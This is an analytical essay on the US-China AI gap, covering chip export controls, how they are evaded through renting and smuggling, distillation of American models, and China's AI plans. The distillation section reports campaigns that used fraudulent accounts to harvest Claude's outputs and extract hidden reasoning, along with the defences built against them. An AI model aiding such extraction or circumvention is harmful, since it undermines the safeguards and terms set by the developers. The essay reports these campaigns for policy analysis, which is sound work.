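The faster the field moves, the fewer months a given advantage in chips is worth. The predicted lag depends just as much on which ratio is used. With a 16-fold advantage, the formula gives 13 months, about six more than testers observe, and the Institute for Progress attributes most of the difference to distillation. With a 5-fold advantage, it gives 7.5 months, close to the observed lag, which leaves almost nothing to explain. The 16-fold figure is the better one to use here because it compares laboratories, which build the models, rather than countries.

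The formula also works badly for single breakthroughs. If R1 took a tenth of o1's computation, the formula implies that it should have arrived almost 11 months after o1. DeepSeek needed only four months because OpenAI had already shown that the approach worked.

### What the export controls cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, runs the export controls. Nvidia responded to the first limits, set in October 2022, by making slightly altered chips, the A800 and H800, that fell just outside them. Heim says these chips made DeepSeek's rise possible. The Bureau revised its limits a year after the first ones, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

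US export rules rate chips by "total processing performance", which is roughly a chip's peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 rates 15,832 and its newer B200 about 36,000, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell China chips that rate below 21,000 and stay under a limit on memory speed. It now considers each application on its merits. The change covers the H200 but not the B200, and it applies only to direct shipments from the United States. The notice in the Federal Register (2026) keeps the presumption of refusal for chips that reach China through other countries and for Chinese-owned companies abroad.

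TIME reported an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, that the change might lead Chinese companies to buy up to 890,000 H200s, more than double the number of chips that Chinese factories were likely to make in 2026. But Beijing told its AI companies to hold off buying them, to protect the domestic chip industry. The companies have since bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that are usually found in gaming computers and are just weak enough to escape the controls.

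Other controls aim to stop China from making equivalent chips itself. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and the American and Dutch governments have kept them out of China since 2019. The Bureau restricted many other chipmaking tools in 2022 and updated the list in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). In December 2024 it extended the controls to foreign-made machines that contain any American chip. It presumes that every foreign-made machine contains one, so the rule touches virtually every chipmaking machine in the world, according to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*. The ban covers all of China for some machines, but for most others it covers only factories that the Bureau connects with advanced chips. Anthropic complains that China can still get some of the older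 deep-ultraviolet machines and have them serviced.

The December 2024 rules also stopped sales of high-bandwidth memory, the very fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip. The plan had leaked in July, and Heim says Chinese firms used the delay to stockpile enough for several years. China still can't make nearly enough of its own. According to 80,000 Hours, only about 16% of the AI chips that Huawei produced in 2026 used Chinese memory.

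Until November 2026, Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could usually rent them abroad. The Bureau's new rule, in force since 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million units of processing performance. That is equivalent to 758 H100s, which would take about five months to repeat the training of R1 on the assumptions above. Linked data centres count as one, so operators can't avoid the limit by splitting work between them. Sellers must find out who their customers' customers are, and if a data centre's operator won't tell them, the Bureau presumes that they knew. Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need a licence whoever the end customer is, with an exception for certain American-related companies, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The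 Cloud* (2026) explains.

The rule has sizeable gaps. It doesn't cover chips inside the United States, and it exempts systems that only recommend products or content, which are a large part of the business of companies such as ByteDance. Its legal basis is also uncertain. The Bureau maintains that renting to a Chinese company that is a data centre's main user has been illegal since 2023. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Bureau's earlier guidance left computing services outside the controls, and that the Bureau had lobbied Congress for a law on remote access.

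### How Chinese companies get round them

Renting was the largest channel. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that the Institute for Progress expected it to supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. Most of the rented capacity is in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. The Financial Times has reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in South-East Asia. Renting was not smuggling if the companies kept within the rules as most lawyers then understood them.

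Smuggling is harder to measure. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. US officials also suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, of passing some of them on. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* reports that the White House has said Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned chips in Thailand. No court has yet tested most of these accusations.

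In the largest known failure of export controls, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about 3 million chip dies (the bare silicon pieces inside a chip) for a company that turned out to be acting for Huawei. Heim calculates that the dies gave China computing power equal to about a million H100s, far more than even the highest estimates for smuggled chips.

Enforcement seems to have some effect. After Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. Some of that trade may have moved to other routes.

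In late November Tom's Hardware relayed a Reuters report that Zhipu had delayed its releases because it had lost access to advanced chips, and a Bloomberg report that data centres in Asia now had spare capacity. The two reports are consistent, but it is too early to attribute much of this to the November rule on remote access to US chips. The rule had been in force for eight days by then, and according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), operators with Chinese customers have 90 days to obtain a licence, which puts the deadline in mid-February 2027. Operators may be turning Chinese customers away in advance, or the earlier crackdown in Malaysia may be the cause.

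### What China can make, and what it can afford

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans, which projects that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. This percentage can halve even if Huawei's output grows, because Nvidia is expanding much faster. 80,000 Hours estimates that the US produces about 50 times as much AI compute as China. The gap in the compute available to each country is far smaller, because China runs so much of its AI on American chips. Before the November rule, 80,000 Hours expected American chips to provide about two-thirds of Chinese AI compute by the end of 2027.

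Chinese chips are also weaker than Nvidia's. Heim estimated in 2025 that China would need about 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s. The gap looks wider in the next generation. For low-precision arithmetic, Tom's Hardware lists Huawei's coming Ascend 950DT at 2 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion operations a second) and Nvidia's Rubin at 35 to 50, depending on the workload. Huawei can compensate by linking more chips, but this takes more silicon, memory and power for the same result.

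Export controls explain only part of China's compute shortage. Kyle Chan told a House committee that Chinese laboratories, especially start-ups, are also short of capital. Stanford counted $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the United States against $12.4 billion in China, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), though this leaves out Chinese state money. The AI Futures Project estimated that in 2025 Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips, and that the controls made compute about 60% more expensive for them. Together, these estimates imply that American companies bought about 6.4 times as much compute. Without the controls, the same spending would still have left a fourfold gap. But Chinese companies might spend more if they could buy the chips they wanted, so the controls probably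 have a larger effect than this suggests.

### Could talent, electricity or data make up for it?

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, thinks China's other strengths matter little at the frontier, though many people expect them to put China ahead of the United States.

Optimists about Chinese AI point to well-known researchers who have returned from America, such as Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin. Qian replies that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic at the end of 2025, and Qian puts Chinese salaries at about an eighth of American ones. Epoch finds a much smaller gap for junior researchers, who earn about twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek after adjusting for purchasing power.

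But Qian's 87% describes people who had already settled in America by 2019. Stanford's AI Index reports that the migration of AI talent to the United States has fallen by 89%. Both figures can be true, but the second matters more for the future. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers, judging by papers at the field's main conference, are of Chinese origin. 80,000 Hours says that more and more of those who studied in China are staying there.

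The AI Futures Project argues that even a large advantage in talent would do little without chips. In its model, a thousandfold increase in top-quality researchers speeds up progress only 25-fold, because the researchers run short of compute for experiments. It concludes that a two- to fourfold Chinese advantage in talent would have almost no effect. That conclusion is too strong, because if the relationship is a power law, the same numbers imply that four times the talent would make research nearly twice as fast, although rivals would soon pick up many of the discoveries.

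Electricity is China's clearest advantage. China generates about twice as much as the United States and has plenty of the spare capacity that data centres need. Qian's objections, that China has less electricity per person and that industry uses almost two-thirds of it, therefore have little force. In *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that China keeps a reserve margin of 80 to 100%, against about 15% on American regional grids, and added more than 400 gigawatts of capacity in 2024, over ten times the American increase. Much of the new Chinese capacity was solar and wind power, which runs only part of the time. Chhabra is Anthropic's head of national security and wants tighter chip controls, but these wouldn't affect China's electricity supply, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate it.

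But Qian is right that power is of little use without chips. Cheap electricity lets China use less efficient chips, but it can't make up for the lack of memory or ASML's machines. China's advantage in electricity could become decisive if the United States had more chips than it could power, and Chhabra warned that electricity shortages might constrain American data centres.

The weakest argument is that China's surveillance and huge population of internet users give its developers more data to train on. Chinese and American laboratories learn mostly from the same Western internet, because Chinese accounts for only about 1.1% of web content and the big Chinese platforms keep their data to themselves. Raw text also matters less than it did. Developers first train a model on huge amounts of text and then on specialised tasks. This second stage took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined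 compute in early 2024, and the research firm SemiAnalysis projects that it will take 55% by late 2026. It needs carefully made exercises with answers that a computer can check, and China's industry for producing them is young. In AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, a former ByteDance researcher described shortages of both good training data and chips in China.

### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

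Jensen Huang argued, while he ran Nvidia, that selling China more chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology. DeepSeek is adapting its software to Huawei's chips, which gives this some support, because a company that has made such a change has less reason to go back. Scarcity may also have led Chinese companies to do more with less. Bloomberg Intelligence describes their approach as leaner and more efficient than the American one, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*.

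Anthropic replies that Beijing launched its main programmes for chip independence years before the controls, and that these programmes have produced little at the frontier. It also quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and Nvidia wants to sell to them, so both have a commercial interest in what they say.

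When Washington was willing to sell the H200 chip to China, Beijing told Chinese companies to hold off, giving up compute they badly wanted in order to protect domestic chipmakers. It evidently believes that American imports would hurt those chipmakers, so the American controls probably help them. The decision also showed that China will pursue self-sufficiency even when it can buy American chips. The controls are therefore likely to speed up a project that China would have pursued anyway, while leaving its laboratories short of compute in the meantime.

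How long China's chip shortage lasts depends mainly on its supply of chipmaking machines and memory, which extra demand for Huawei's chips can't quickly increase. The AI Futures Project expects China to make significant numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if the United States keeps enforcing its export controls poorly, and in the late 2030s if it enforces them well and extends them to key components. The Project forecasts that the decisive period for AI will come in 2027 and 2028, when chips would still hold China back. If that period comes in the 2030s instead, it thinks China will be in a strong position.

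## How much does Chinese progress depend on American models?

Given China's shortage of chips, its models would be expected to trail American ones by 13 months. They trail by about half that, and the Institute for Progress attributes most of the difference to distillation.

### What a student model learns from its teacher

After a model has learned from ordinary text, the second stage of its training relies heavily on reinforcement learning. Developers let the model try many solutions to a problem and adjust it so that the successful ones become more likely. This is expensive because most attempts at a hard problem fail. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 tries, the developer pays for about 1,000 attempts for each success the model can learn from.

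Distillation skips much of this search by training a weaker "student" model to reproduce worked solutions from a stronger "teacher". The student gets guidance at every step, whereas reinforcement learning often provides feedback only on whether the final answer was right. Distillation is simple and mostly uncontroversial, and American companies routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own best models for customers.

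Training a small model on a stronger model's output can improve it substantially. Hindustan Times describes an experiment in which DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model. The small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. DeepSeek owned the stronger model, so the experiment isn't evidence that it copied anyone, but the method works the same way whoever owns that model.

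A student model's performance depends heavily on its size. In Epoch AI's comparison on AIME, a maths competition, DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8%, while its student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Maths results also overstate how much distillation helps in general. To reach a given score on a general maths benchmark, the students needed at least hundreds of times less initial training, but on graduate-level science questions they needed only several times less. Distilled models tend to be weaker at recalling facts, and developers may have tuned them to particular tests. A laboratory that wants a model to reason well across many kinds of task still has to do a lot of reinforcement learning itself.

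### What Anthropic alleges

Anthropic made its first detailed accusations in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had exchanged more than 16 million messages with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reported far larger numbers and accused seven Chinese developers.

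| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | none | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | none | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no figure | |
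| SenseTime | none | no figure | |

These counts are uncertain. Between the two reports, Anthropic told the Senate that Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges from April to June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. If that figure included all of Alibaba's exchanges through the end of June, at least 122 million of the 151 million must have taken place in July. That would average almost 4 million a day, but Anthropic puts the peak at nearly 3 million. Either the earlier count stopped before the end of June, or Anthropic later traced more of the traffic to Alibaba.

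Not every exchange was a training example, either. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, sent back its answers, and kept at least some of those answers for training. If so, some people who thought they were judging Kimi were judging Claude, though this can't have affected tests on downloaded copies of Kimi. Other exchanges were used to grade answers, clean up data or write software.

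The 150,000 exchanges alleged in February probably made little difference to DeepSeek. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens (word fragments) from Claude, or about 7,700 per exchange. At the same length, DeepSeek's exchanges would have yielded just over 1 billion tokens, compared with the 4 billion that Epoch estimates are enough to distil R1. Nathan Lambert, who studies how developers train open models, called the impact of the February campaigns "very mixed" in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. The 12.1 million exchanges alleged in July could have mattered much more.

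Anthropic has a large stake in this question. It competes with the companies it accuses, and it wants Congress to outlaw large-scale distillation and tighten the chip controls. It also uses the accusations to defend those controls, arguing that they look ineffective only because much of China's progress comes from American models. In its paper on 2028, Anthropic says that closing the loopholes on distillation and chips could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Outsiders can't inspect the account records behind its accusations.

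Other evidence makes the basic charge hard to dismiss, however. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of free-riding in a memo to Congress that TechInformed quotes, and Google has reported similar campaigns. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency jointly said that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from American models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). The agencies may have relied partly on the companies' own data. The most persuasive testimony comes from the Chinese side, which has less reason to exaggerate. A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that some laboratories distilled from Claude "just to be fast". Chinese models also sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, though they could have learned this from chatbot conversations posted online.

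Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation is behind their progress, Tom's Hardware reports, which leaves open whether they used it. In August *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, defended distillation as a legitimate technique that keeps AI open to the world and dismissed the claim that it is theft of intellectual property.

The legal position is less clear than words like "theft" suggest. Helen Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, told the Senate that the three American companies treat these campaigns as breaches of their terms of service, which is a contractual matter. Fortune (2026) also found it hard to distinguish the alleged abuse from standard industry practice. Many Chinese researchers see nothing wrong with using American models this way, because American laboratories built their own models on internet text they took for free.

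### Where the 6.5 months come from

The Institute for Progress estimated that distillation could help Chinese laboratories close 6.5 months of the 13-month American lead. It relied on evidence that ChinaTalk calls useful but scarce, such as the experiments with models distilled from R1. 80,000 Hours says a gain of that size is like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

The two ways of putting it are equivalent. Having 16 times as much compute gives the leader a 13-month lead, which implies that its effective compute grows 13-fold a year. At that rate, having four times as much is worth 6.5 months, half that lead.

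The weak point of the 6.5-month estimate is its assumption that distillation saves fourfold in compute. Epoch AI guesses that the saving is several-fold but probably not tenfold, and calls the evidence patchy. A twofold saving would be worth 3.2 months, a sixfold saving 8.4 and a tenfold saving 10.8. Epoch's guess doesn't independently confirm the Institute's figure, since both draw on the R1 experiments. In those experiments, small models learned from a much stronger one and were tested mostly on maths and science. Moonshot and Alibaba are training very large models that are already good at reasoning, so another million of Claude's answers may teach them less. A range of three to eight months is more defensible than 6.5.

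Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times, which puts the current gap at three to six months. The Institute also estimates that the gap would double, from 6.5 months to 13. The two estimates are proportionally similar and differ in months mainly because they start from different gaps.

Without any American help, China's lag would probably be longer than the 13 months. The calculation assumes that Chinese laboratories learn American methods as soon as American laboratories do, but without help they would have to work out those methods themselves.

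### Following without copying answers

ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", from cycling, where a rider close behind the leader faces less wind. Distillation is one way to draft, but a follower would save money even if it never trained on an American model's answers.

One way that laboratories behind the leaders save money is by buying training material later. Specialist firms sell datasets and sets of practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and the leading laboratories pay a premium to have them first. Months later the sellers offer the same material more widely and for far less. ChinaTalk gives the example of two otherwise identical laboratories, one of which waits a few months, pays a tenth of the price for the same training and has money left for other things. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* reasonably concludes that being months behind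 needn't mean being worse at research. Part of the lag may be the time needed for an exclusive contract to end and for the follower to train on what it has bought.

Followers also run fewer failed experiments, because the leader has already shown what works. That knowledge can help even when the leader publishes little. Epoch AI cites a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. American companies have also influenced which problems Chinese companies work on. A source familiar with DeepSeek told AI Under Heaven that, without ChatGPT, the company would probably be working on self-driving cars by now.

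Chinese developers use American models as research tools too. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude to help build its training infrastructure and practice tasks, and to study new model designs. This kind of help is hard to classify as distillation, but developers would lose it if they lost access to Claude.

American companies also use Chinese ideas and data. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used output from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in an early stage of training its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. This was legal because Moonshot publishes its models. American companies can also read the technical reports that Chinese laboratories publish. But the leading American companies have less to gain from Chinese models' output, because their own models are usually better.

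### What Chinese laboratories have invented

Much of the original Chinese work is about getting more out of scarce chips. When a language model reads a text, it compares each word with all the earlier ones, a step called attention. A text of 100,000 words requires about 5 billion comparisons, and doubling the length roughly quadruples the number. DeepSeek's Sparse Attention picks out the earlier words most likely to matter and skips the rest. If it kept 2,000 for each word, the model would need at most 200 million full comparisons, 25 times fewer. Z.ai has adopted the method. Moonshot has developed a different form of attention that handles up to a million tokens while using much less memory.

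DeepSeek also found a way to compress the data a model stores about text it has already processed. Moonshot designed one version of Kimi to store each parameter in 4 bits instead of the more usual 16, which takes a quarter of the memory. American companies work on all these problems too, but the problems matter more to Chinese companies because they have fewer chips.

Chan (2026) told the House committee on competition with the CCP that distillation does not fully explain how Chinese laboratories built world-class models. He pointed to published innovations that American researchers recognise as genuine, and argued that distillation can improve a model only so far. He also called the distillation campaigns serious and wanted the government to stop them. His testimony is compatible with the Institute's estimate, which attributes at least half of Chinese progress to other factors. A laboratory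 also needs considerable skill to turn millions of Claude's answers into a good model.

A distilled model can even outperform the original at some tasks. In April the White House said that distilled models don't replicate the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026) argued the same month, in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, that this was no longer always true, citing the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.1. Imitation alone could hardly produce such a result, but a developer can use distillation to reach a good starting point and then improve the model through its own reinforcement learning.

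ByteDance is the clearest test of how far a Chinese company can get without distillation. According to AI Under Heaven, it distilled OpenAI's products until 2023, then banned its staff from distilling any closed model. Its Dola-Seed 2.0 was still the top Chinese model in Arena's public votes in March 2026. If ByteDance kept to its policy, a Chinese laboratory could get very close to the frontier, at least as ordinary users see it, without directly copying Claude or ChatGPT.

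ByteDance may have copied American models indirectly. The 2023 ban didn't cover open-weight models, some of which had learned from American ones. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) warns that distillation gives the whole Chinese AI industry lasting gains in this way. ByteDance also has far more money than DeepSeek or Moonshot, so other companies might not be able to follow its example.

In July 2026 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, extended the ban to every model from outside the company. According to the Chinese news outlet LatePost, Zhang told staff that distillation only reproduced what Claude could already do, so it would let ByteDance keep closing the gap but make it hard to pull ahead. He admitted that giving it up was making the company fall behind. The Information reported a different motive, that ByteDance wanted to avoid angering the White House, and both could be true. DeepSeek's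 founder, Liang Wenfeng, made the same argument as Zhang two years earlier, saying that China would "forever be a follower" unless it moved from imitation to originality.

The most common American account, that "China" distils American models, therefore treats companies with different strategies as one. Interconnected, whose author visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories after the February report, objected that Anthropic had accused only three of them. The objection is weaker now that seven have been accused, including Alibaba, but it still holds for ByteDance.

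### The defences of autumn 2026

After discovering in August that outsiders could get at their models' hidden reasoning, Anthropic and OpenAI did more to conceal it and to detect attempts to harvest it. Anthropic has also begun charging for requests that Claude refuses because it suspects distillation. The company says early evidence shows that distillers now collect 90 to 99% less data. OpenAI says its testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now succeed in under 1%. According to Hindustan Times, the measures might cost Anthropic 5 to 7% of its revenue, which suggests that the company believes the problem is real.

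The difference between a 90% cut and a 99% cut is important. Anthropic's September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges. A 90% cut would leave 19 million, more than the total Anthropic reported in February. A 99% cut would leave 1.9 million. That is still over twice the 800,000 examples in DeepSeek's experiment, but the exchanges would be shared among several companies and would probably contain less of the reasoning that makes them valuable.

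Anthropic expects distillers to find ways round the new measures. Concealment also works less well for software than for maths problems, because a customer with a maths problem needs only the answer, while one who pays for software has to receive the code. Chinese developers seem to have drawn on American models most for coding. MiniMax's campaign, which made up about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges in the February report, concentrated on coding, and Alibaba's targeted software engineering among other things.

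It is too early to see the full effect of the new defences on Chinese models. According to Tom's Hardware, The Information has reported that DeepSeek is struggling with them. But a training run can take three months, so models released in November may have learned from data collected in the summer. If distillation narrows the gap by three to eight months, and the defences hold, the gap should grow noticeably during 2027.

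The new limits on renting American chips abroad will begin to affect Chinese companies at about the same time as the new defences against distillation, so it will be difficult to separate the two effects. Comparing ByteDance with its Chinese rivals may help. ByteDance trains its best models on rented chips in South-East Asia but says it doesn't distil from other companies, so the chip rules should hurt it and the new defences should hardly affect it. If ByteDance keeps pace with the American frontier while Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu fall back, much of those three companies' earlier progress probably came from distillation.

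## What does China want from AI?

In its published plans, the Chinese government treats AI mainly as a way to make the rest of the economy more productive. None of the three most important plans makes AGI a target. The government could depart from these plans or have secret ones, but the published plans guide a lot of spending and are the best available evidence of what it wants.

### What the plans ask for, and who pays

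China's 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan alarmed Washington by setting a 2030 deadline for world leadership in AI. The plan also encouraged the use of AI in manufacturing, health care, transport, public administration and the armed forces, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) reports that by 2030 Beijing wants an AI industry worth $100 billion and more than $1 trillion of additional value in other industries. Chinese planners therefore hope to benefit most from the industries that use AI.

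In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, made adoption the centre of its AI policy. Its AI Plus initiative sets targets for science, industry, public services, government and international cooperation. The best-known goal, as described in VandeHei's *Inside China's mind on AI* (2026), is to integrate AI across 90% of the economy by 2030. China could meet that goal with models well behind the frontier if they were cheap and reliable. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* says the AI Plus document doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and likens it to Internet Plus, a 2015 initiative to spread internet technology through the economy.

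The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions AI 52 times in 141 pages, about five times as often as the previous one, and has a chapter on computing power. Its measures include testing robots in sectors short of workers and introducing AI "agents", which carry out tasks with little human guidance, according to a Reuters report in HotNews.ro's *Noul plan cincinal al Chinei îndeamnă la o transformare radicală a economiei*. On AGI, the plan says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". It is much more forceful about chips. Chan notes that it calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American export controls.

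Ministries and local governments pay for all this in many ways. A new $138 billion national venture-capital fund has robots and other AI-equipped machines as a key target, and a separate fund for AI start-ups has $8.2 billion. The governments of Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by up to half. Beijing also subsidises customers who use existing models. At one technology park outside the capital, the city government gives companies free computing power worth tens of millions of dollars, according to a New York Times report relayed by enikos.gr's *Σι Τζινπίνγκ*.

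The same report cites economists' estimate that state-guided funds put more than $184 billion into Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023. That averages only about $8 billion a year, although most of it probably came late in the period. In 2025, the government and state banks promised hundreds of billions more. This money is spread across many companies, customers and data centres, and none of the known programmes is a budget for one laboratory to build AGI.

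China has pressing domestic reasons to want AI in its factories and hospitals. Its population has fallen for four years in a row, and it has nearly as many people over 60 as the entire US population. Robots could do the work of retiring employees, and patients in poor rural areas could consult digital versions of specialists from the big cities. But automation could also worsen youth unemployment, which is already at 19%.

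### Preference or necessity?

Chan told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI to boost many industries and services, not to build AGI. Luong describes a similar strategy as two loops. In the digital loop, cheap open models attract developers, whose adaptations make the models more attractive to others. Alibaba's Qwen models alone have more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face. In the physical loop, factories and robots that use AI produce data that companies can use to improve the AI. Beijing has encouraged this by letting companies record data as an asset on their balance sheets.

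Chip controls do little to interrupt the physical loop, so Luong thinks China could gain a lasting advantage from industrial data even if its best models stayed behind. This is still mostly a forecast. China installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, but that doesn't show that data from those robots has improved Chinese models.

Translation adds to the confusion about what China is aiming for. The Chinese term usually translated as "artificial general intelligence" puts "general" before "artificial", and Transformer translates it as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". Luong says that Chinese documents use it for broadly capable systems, without necessarily comparing them to human minds. The line in the Five-Year Plan may therefore be much less ambitious than it seems in English. But the term doesn't exclude human-level AI, so we can't tell from the wording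 alone which meaning was intended.

Luong leaves open whether China chose this strategy or had to settle for it. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, told Transformer that it wouldn't make sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on scale when they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If these constraints are the only reason for the strategy, Beijing might well aim for AGI once it had the chips.

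The size of Chinese training runs suggests that necessity is only part of the explanation. In Luong's figures for 2025, the largest American run, for xAI's Grok 4, used 5 × 10^26 operations, about 33 times as many as the 1.5 × 10^25 used in the largest Chinese run, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. If H100 chips rent for $2 an hour and run at 40% of their peak speed, a run the size of Grok 4's would cost about $700 million and use 145,000 of them for 100 days. The cost is only about 0.5% of the new national fund. The chips are harder to get, but the dies that Huawei obtained from TSMC had the computing power of about a million H100s.

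Huawei's chips are harder to use than Nvidia's, and a laboratory needs far more compute for experiments than for one final training run. Even so, the Chinese government could probably have gathered enough chips in one place to match Grok 4 if it had been determined to, and there is no public sign that it tried.

### Ó hÉigeartaigh and the "dangerous fiction"

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, goes further and argues that American companies are racing each other to AGI and citing China as the justification. He calls the idea that the US and China are racing for a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction".

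In a 2025 article for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, say that most of the influential policy advisers in Beijing do not expect AGI soon and regard current methods as promising but probably inadequate. China's leaders have not made AGI a national priority, and it is unclear whether they would want it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also found no sign of a state project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

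The other half of the argument is about America. As early as 2017, according to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars of public money so that his company could keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In 2024 opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests warned that it would let China take the lead. Rendall and colleagues note that, in the same year, the US-China Commission recommended that the United States start its own Manhattan Project for AGI. The commission has since published Luong's paper on China's adoption strategy.

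These examples show that some American companies profited from fear of China. But they would have profited whether or not the fear was justified, so the examples are weak evidence about Beijing's intentions. The thesis's claims about those intentions depend on Chinese documents, the views of Chinese advisers and the lack of a visible state project.

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, as quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Ó hÉigeartaigh calls it plausible that AI will at some point let the leading country keep its advantage indefinitely and turn it into lasting global power. This makes his thesis less reassuring, because if Chinese officials just don't believe in that possibility yet, they could start racing as soon as they changed their minds.

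He therefore worries, as Arbel and Tokson do, that American talk of a race could bring one about. There is some evidence that such talk already affects the debate in China. When the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, many AI experts were at a conference in Shanghai. One Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

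### Evidence of larger ambitions

Several Chinese company leaders say they want AGI. Alibaba's Eddie Wu has called it the company's primary objective. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and formerly of OpenAI, said at an event in June 2026 that China should have a long-term organisation for building it. Local authorities co-hosted the event and senior Beijing officials took part, according to NDTV's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Yao Shunyu Joins Tencent to Lead China’s AGI Push*. Their presence shows that officials are comfortable with the ambition, but they may not share it.

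Some companies are also openly interested in AI that improves itself, the development most likely to turn a small lead into a large one. jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

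Transformer gives such statements less weight because the companies' budgets are small. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. But a company may want to build AGI even if it can't afford to. Some Chinese scientists also have a different route to AGI in mind. Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, think that a true AGI must be able to act in the physical world. In their view, Beijing's spending on robots is also spending on AGI.

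President Xi Jinping's description of AI as an "epoch-making" technology is weak evidence that China is racing to build superintelligence, though American writers sometimes quote it as proof that he sees what is at stake. China's economic planning agency compares AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Those technologies also changed the world, but countries gained from them mainly by using them widely.

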